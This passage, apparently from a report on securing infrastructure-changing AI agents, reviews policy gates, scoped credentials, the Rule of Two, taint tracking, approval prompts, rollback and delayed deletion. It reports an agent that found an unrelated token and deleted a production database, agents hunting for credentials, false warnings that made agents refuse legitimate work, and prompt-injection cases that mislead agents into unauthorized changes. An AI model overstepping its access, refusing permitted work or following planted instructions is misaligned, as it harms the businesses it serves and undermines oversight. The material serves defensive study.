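A gate also cannot make an agent carry out a change that it should. A false warning in a ticket might persuade the agent to leave the packet size alone, and the gate would have nothing to refuse. Xiao found that instructions to be cautious make this problem worse. Across 51 pairs of tasks, false warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from doing legitimate work 9.8% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 86.3% under a cautious one. A company with a working gate therefore has some reason to leave the strongest warnings about caution out of its prompt, because the lost work is harder to justify when the prompt is not its only protection.

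### Gates tested with stronger models

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) gives some evidence that better models still need a gate. In a simulated airline, agents answered customers and edited bookings through tools that would carry out even forbidden changes. Before each change, four gates compared it with the booking database and the airline's rules. In 43 of 250 trials, GPT-5.2 attempted changes that the gates refused. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and there was no replication. The gates also raised the older GPT-4o-mini's success rate, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and that improvement did replicate.

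One of the airline tasks resembles a forged approval: a customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. In tests on two older models, the agents handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on what the customer said.

In the same study, Reddy and colleagues checked every refusal against the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Because the gates are deterministic code, they repeat a wrong decision whenever they get the same input. The software also let a call through if a gate crashed, which may suit a benchmark but would be a poor choice for a firewall.

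The Leeds gate mostly tests whether two values are equal, which is easier to get right than baggage rules. But an equality test can still fail when the same value is written in different ways. In *NetInjectBench*, the software had to standardize about 77% of the undefended agents' outputs before scoring them, because the models used nonstandard names for arguments, devices or times. Without this step, an exact comparison would refuse many approved changes. Careless standardizing could make two different changes look the same and let an unapproved one through.

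Other groups have tested gates against planted instructions on AgentDojo, but these gates enforce general rules and don't look up an approval for each change. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Adding their rules to a prompt that repeated the user's request cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded when either of two rule-based systems guarded Claude Haiku 4.5.

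*aiAuthZ* (2026) found less benefit from a gate. In 20 banking tests, two current models resisted the attack without any defence. A list of known payees brought no measurable gain and cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A record approving that payment would have avoided the loss, but someone would have had to create it.

The largest test against human attackers is a public contest to trick a banking agent into sending money. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that 74.6% of attempts succeeded when the gate's policy was permissive, and none of 879 succeeded when it was restrictive. The restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it was equivalent to blocking the tool. The result shows that the gate could block transfers even when people persuaded the model to make them,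 but it isn't evidence that a gate can tell good transfers from bad. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system, and contestants chose which version to attack.

A company could use a second model instead of a gate to avoid writing rules in code. *NOMOS* (2026) compared the two in a simulated airline and found no significant difference in how many tasks succeeded. The model made 347 extra calls over 250 simulated conversations, while the gate took about three millionths of a second per decision. A smaller, locally run model performed significantly worse than the gate.

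*KedgeFlow* comes closest to real infrastructure work, but He and Yu used a scripted agent and a mock target on a single computer. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a gate on a live network with a company's own change records. The main uncertainty in that setting is how often engineers' records are complete and precise enough for an exact match. Many change requests probably state a change's purpose in a sentence and leave the exact configuration to whoever makes it. A company could measure this by first running the gate in a mode that logs the changes it would have refused but allows them, which *AGATE* supports. Planted text could still lead the agent to change settings during the trial.

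## Limiting permissions, requiring approval and undoing changes

A policy gate compares each change with an approval record, but it only works if the agent has no other way to make the change. On 24 April 2026, without any prompt injection, an agent used a credential it had found in a file to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses.

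### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request. That request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

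The staging task, the credential error, the purpose of the token and the nine seconds all come from Crane's account. Railway confirms the central facts in its own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the request immediately.

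Reports differ on whether all the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months, which matches Crane's first post, written when his newest usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane agreed, so Techzine's report is probably out of date.

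The deletion was an unauthorized change, though to a storage volume rather than a setting. The token was valid and the API accepted it, but nobody had asked for or approved the deletion.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The agent also quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a database isn't a git command, and the instruction evidently didn't prevent it.

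Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways an agent can do this kind of damage without an attacker. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log that starts the same way, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. The log also includes an attempt to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic gives no rate for these incidents. Opus 4.6 also ran dangerous commands on some of LogJack's benign logs.

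Filters that look for planted text don't help here. A limit on what the agent can do should work whatever caused the bad call, so PocketOS is a fair test of each limit below.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. For an agent, the credentials that someone handed it are only part of its access. If $C$ is the set of credentials the agent can read and $P(c)$ is what credential $c$ permits, the agent can do everything in

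$$P_{\text{agent}} = \bigcup_{c \in C} P(c)$$

The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but $C$ included a token that covered the company's whole Railway account.

A credential can be limited to part of a system. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be tied to one environment. A token tied to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

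But Crane had made this token to add and remove his services' web domains, a job that presumably required access to production. He says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, and the three ordinary kinds that Abdelwahab lists differ only in how much of the account they cover. If so, even the narrowest token for that job could have deleted the live database. Preventing the deletion would have required a token that could only edit domains.

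Credentials can also be short-lived. One that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway's MCP server now uses short-lived tokens that are never saved to disk, and the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) advises developers never to keep production credentials in a file, and to use temporary extra privileges when they need production data. It suggests environment variables as a safer place, but the agent in Anthropic's log searched those too. It is safer for software outside the agent to hold the credential and attach it to calls that the software has checked, as He and Yu's gate does.

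Agents also need their own accounts. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, who wants each agent to have a separate account with minimal rights and its own audit trail. The Leeds agent should arguably have two accounts, one that can read tickets, logs and traffic counters at any time, and another that can configure the Leeds router but has a working credential only during an approved change window. Text planted on Monday afternoon could still mislead the agent, but it would have no credential that could change the router. Engineers could also tell the agent's changes from their own in the router's log. The separation fails if the agent can find the writing credential while it is only supposed to be reading.

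Narrow credentials take time to maintain, because somebody must set them up again whenever the agent's job changes. They also can't block harmful uses of a permission while allowing legitimate ones, which is why the Ghostjacking DNS edit went through.

### The Rule of Two

Another kind of limit restricts combinations of access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

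- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs "another reliable means of validation". A policy gate that checks approval records would presumably count.

The Leeds agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets from strangers, has access to a live router and can change its configuration. Removing C leaves an agent that diagnoses faults and proposes fixes for an engineer to apply. Removing B means letting the agent experiment only on a test network. Removing A is harder. Meta gives the example of a coding agent that works inside a company's infrastructure, with a filter that admits only content from approved authors. The retail chain could filter tickets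 in the same way, but the router's log contains device names that outsiders chose, so the log would need cleaning too.

The rule therefore excludes an agent that reads whatever input arrives overnight and repairs the network unsupervised, which is what many companies want most. Meta acknowledges that the rule suits such background work poorly, because human approval there is disruptive or ineffective.

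An agent may change its combination partway through a session, as long as the change stops planted text from leading to harm. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests splitting the work between sessions instead. One session writes a research plan, a second with no sensitive access searches the web and saves its findings, and a third uses them to make the repair. A person reads each file before the next session starts. Without that check, planted text could pass from one session to the next, as it did from Seer to Cursor.

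The rule depends heavily on what a company considers sensitive. Untrusted content (A) and a write tool (C) are enough for an unauthorized change, so an agent with both is safe only if nothing it can change matters. A manager might not think of the alert threshold for the Leeds link as sensitive, and an agent could then silence the alarm while complying with the rule.

Meta's rule wouldn't have helped PocketOS. As Crane describes the session, the agent had sensitive access and the power to change things but read nothing from an outsider, and the rule allows an agent two of these three properties. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

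### Taint tracking

Taint tracking is finer-grained than the Rule of Two because it follows individual values instead of whole sessions. It resembles the trust levels that could have stopped Seer from misleading Cursor, but each label lists the sources behind a value. It keeps values with the wrong label out of sensitive arguments, such as the address in a DNS record.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines labels with a plan fixed in advance. Suppose the engineer asks the Leeds agent to set the router's packet size to the figure the network team gives in the ticket.

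1. A planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the figure and applies it to the router.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the ticket arrives, the software labels the text with its authors.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns 1,400. The software gives that number the labels of everything the second model read.
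4. Before the write call, the software checks the number's labels against the sources allowed for that argument.
5. If they are allowed, the change runs. Otherwise the software refuses it or asks a person.

With $L(x)$ for the set of sources behind a value and $S(a)$ for the sources allowed in argument $a$, the two rules are

$$L\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) = \bigcup_i L(x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{allow only if } L(a) \subseteq S(a)$$

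In the Ghostjacking attack, the new DNS address came from a blocked stranger's request, so the check would have rejected the edit however convincing the text was. The stranger's text also couldn't have added a DNS edit to a task that didn't include one, because the planning model would have finished before the log was read.

The check would also refuse the Leeds change if the second model read the whole ticket, including the card-terminal firm's reply, because 1,400 would then carry the firm's label as well. To prevent this, the software has to give the model only the network team's comment. Fixed plans suit diagnosis less well, because the sensible next step in tracing a fault depends on what the last one found.

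*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks. That seems a modest loss to accept when an agent can edit a firewall, but AgentDojo's tasks are mostly office work, and the loss could be larger in network repair.

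Labels must survive every time a model rewrites the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that merge their stored memories, in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. Labels can also spread too far, so that a whole summary is labeled untrusted because of one untrusted log line. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or keeping untrusted text in a variable that the agent can pass along without reading, as the FIDES system does.

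Labels alone wouldn't have protected the PocketOS database, because no outsider supplied the command. A plan fixed in advance might have, since the agent decided to delete a volume only after it hit the error. But Cursor's agent could run shell commands, and the deletion was inside the text of one. A system that checks arguments needs tools with clearly defined arguments, which a general command line lacks.

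### Measured and simulated results

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested simpler monitors that check tool calls without tracking labels through each value. Their 13 invented tasks used 12 tools, some of which changed configurations or the target values of industrial equipment. The weakest monitor allowed or refused whole tools, and a stronger one checked arguments. The strictest, which they call task-bound, permitted only the calls and arguments the user's request required and blocked outgoing messages containing confidential data.

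They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks and 78 attack-free runs for each combination of model and defence.

| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Attack-free tasks completed, 1.5B | Attack-free tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Strict argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
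| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor when it was used alone were attempts to put false information in a report that the agent was allowed to write, so no permission check can catch them.

Of these results, the smaller model's attack-free runs most resemble the PocketOS case. Without a monitor, the model made unauthorized calls in 40% of those runs. The task-bound monitor stopped all of these calls, and the share of completed tasks rose from 50% to 71%, so tight limits can improve an error-prone model's work. Adding spotlighting and a detector undid that gain but did not reduce the share of tasks the larger model completed.

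The low attack rates are partly a result of the test's design, because the monitor used the same list of permitted actions that the researchers used to score violations. A company would have to write that list for each task and would sometimes get it wrong. The attacks were also fixed texts, and both models are far weaker than the ones companies use.

The paper's results for taint tracking and human approval come from a simulation with no real model or reviewer. The simulation assumed a compromised model that always obeys the attacker, and rated harm from 0 to 10. With the task-bound monitor alone, average harm was 0.69. Adding human review of risky actions in sessions containing untrusted text reduced it to 0.26. This led to 0.57 review requests per ordinary task and lowered task completion by 0.8 percentage points. When the simulated tracking missed all untrusted text, harm rose only to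 0.69, because the monitor didn't depend on the tracking. That is a good reason to keep the monitor and the tracking separate, even if the exact numbers mean little.

These numbers are based on a fresh reviewer catching 90% of bad requests, but the available evidence suggests that real reviewers do much worse.

### What an approver needs to see

A person can only judge a change that they understand. If Cursor had shown Crane the PocketOS command before running it, he would have seen a web address, a token and a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". Nothing in it says "production". An approver who believed that the agent was working in staging would have had little reason to refuse. (Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone.)

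*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. Previews of the exact changes are more informative, but products mostly show them only for file edits.

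For the Leeds router, the approval prompt should name the device, say whether it is live, show the old value next to the new one, and state who asked for the change and where the new value came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action is recoverable.

Including the agent's own argument for the change is riskier. In the "AI Oops" experiments, an agent made an attacker's false diagnosis more convincing by adding a correct version number. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human approver may need some explanation, but it should come after the facts that the software can establish without relying on the agent.

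### Habitual approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

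The testers had nothing at stake and weren't working on their own systems, so an engineer responsible for a live network would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated reviewer and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 17% is so far below the 90% in the simulation that the simulation almost certainly overestimates what human review adds.

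Reviews of code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents were reliable. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

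*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to monitor the agent's overall work instead of approving each step. This suits draft code much better than firewall rules, because a firewall rule takes effect before anyone can interrupt.

An agent that can keep making requests will eventually get a bad one approved. If a reviewer independently catches 90% of bad requests, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 41%. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that each extra request also lowers the reviewer's catch rate by 7%, which raises the chance to 71%. In their simulation, human review without a monitor failed every time against a compromised model. Denying all requests but the first reduced the rate of severe actions from 100%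 to 17.3% and lowered ordinary task completion by 4.1 percentage points. A hard limit on requests has little downside and would make sense for almost any agent.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to have people review only the changes that need their attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The Leeds agent could then read logs freely, would have to ask before changing the firewall, and could never delete the router's backups.

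People could also approve whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or design, though, so they don't show that people would spot a dangerous step.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still approve actions it should block. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as permission. A second model still has to determine what the user has approved, as when the Leeds engineer says "fix it".

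Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Despite a 13.6% catch rate, this can work if approval requests are rare and clearly show what the change will do. One request to approve deleting the live database might have saved PocketOS. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. He also proposes requiring the volume's name to be typed, which would stop a careless person but not an agent that can look the name up.

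### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Limits and approvals will sometimes fail, so it matters how far a bad change spreads and how quickly someone can reverse it. In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small part of the system first and goes further only if that part keeps working. The retail chain could try a new packet size in Leeds for a day before applying it to the other stores. A staged rollout prevents the kind of spread that happened in June 2025, when Google's faulty policy change went everywhere within seconds.

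Railway has a related feature that collects proposed edits and shows the differences. The edits take effect only when someone deploys them. Railway's own agent leaves destructive operations there for the user to review. The PocketOS agent bypassed this feature by calling the API directly.

Automatic rollback saves the old configuration, applies the new one, runs checks and restores the old version if they fail. Some routers can restore the previous configuration after a few minutes unless somebody confirms the new one. This is useful when a change disconnects the engineer who made it. Someone or something other than the agent has to give the confirmation, because an agent acting on a planted false diagnosis would confirm its own change.

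Both methods work best against changes that break something. A firewall rule that admits an attacker breaks nothing, so it would pass the Leeds trial and be applied to every store. A raised alert threshold is worse, because it may disable the check that would have triggered the rollback. For changes like these, which cause no obvious failure, the company needs to keep a history of old values and have someone review it.

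Undoing an agent's actions also takes more than rewinding its conversation. Shah and Kathrotia note that deleting the last few turns from the agent's text doesn't undo a file it wrote or a request it sent. Any notes it saved need to be removed too. The server that runs the model can also keep traces of the deleted text, because it stores intermediate calculations to save time. In one study they cite, leftover calculations from an abandoned attempt altered a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was gone. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

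### Delayed deletion and what can't be undone

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API call that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that call. Of the limits discussed here, delayed deletion is the one that would most clearly have worked in the PocketOS case. It would have reduced the deletion to a brief outage, regardless of the agent's reasoning or how broad its token's permissions were.

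PocketOS was without its recent data for more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, so PocketOS spent most of that time waiting for contact with the right person.

Crane thought his backups were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion also made the backups appear unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, and the waiting period protects only if the agent can't shorten it or empty the bin.

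A 48-hour window for undoing a deletion is long enough when the deletion takes a business offline, but too short for an archive that somebody opens once a month. Even an obvious deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, perhaps before anyone at a less busy company returns to work.

Some changes cause harm that can't be undone, such as copied customer records or spoiled stock in a cold store. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't recover an email that was sent to the wrong server and read there. Software can hold outgoing messages and requests in a queue until something has checked them, and Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that this reduces irreversible mistakes. Once they leave the queue, they can't be recalled, so a company should require a narrow credential and prior approval for these actions.
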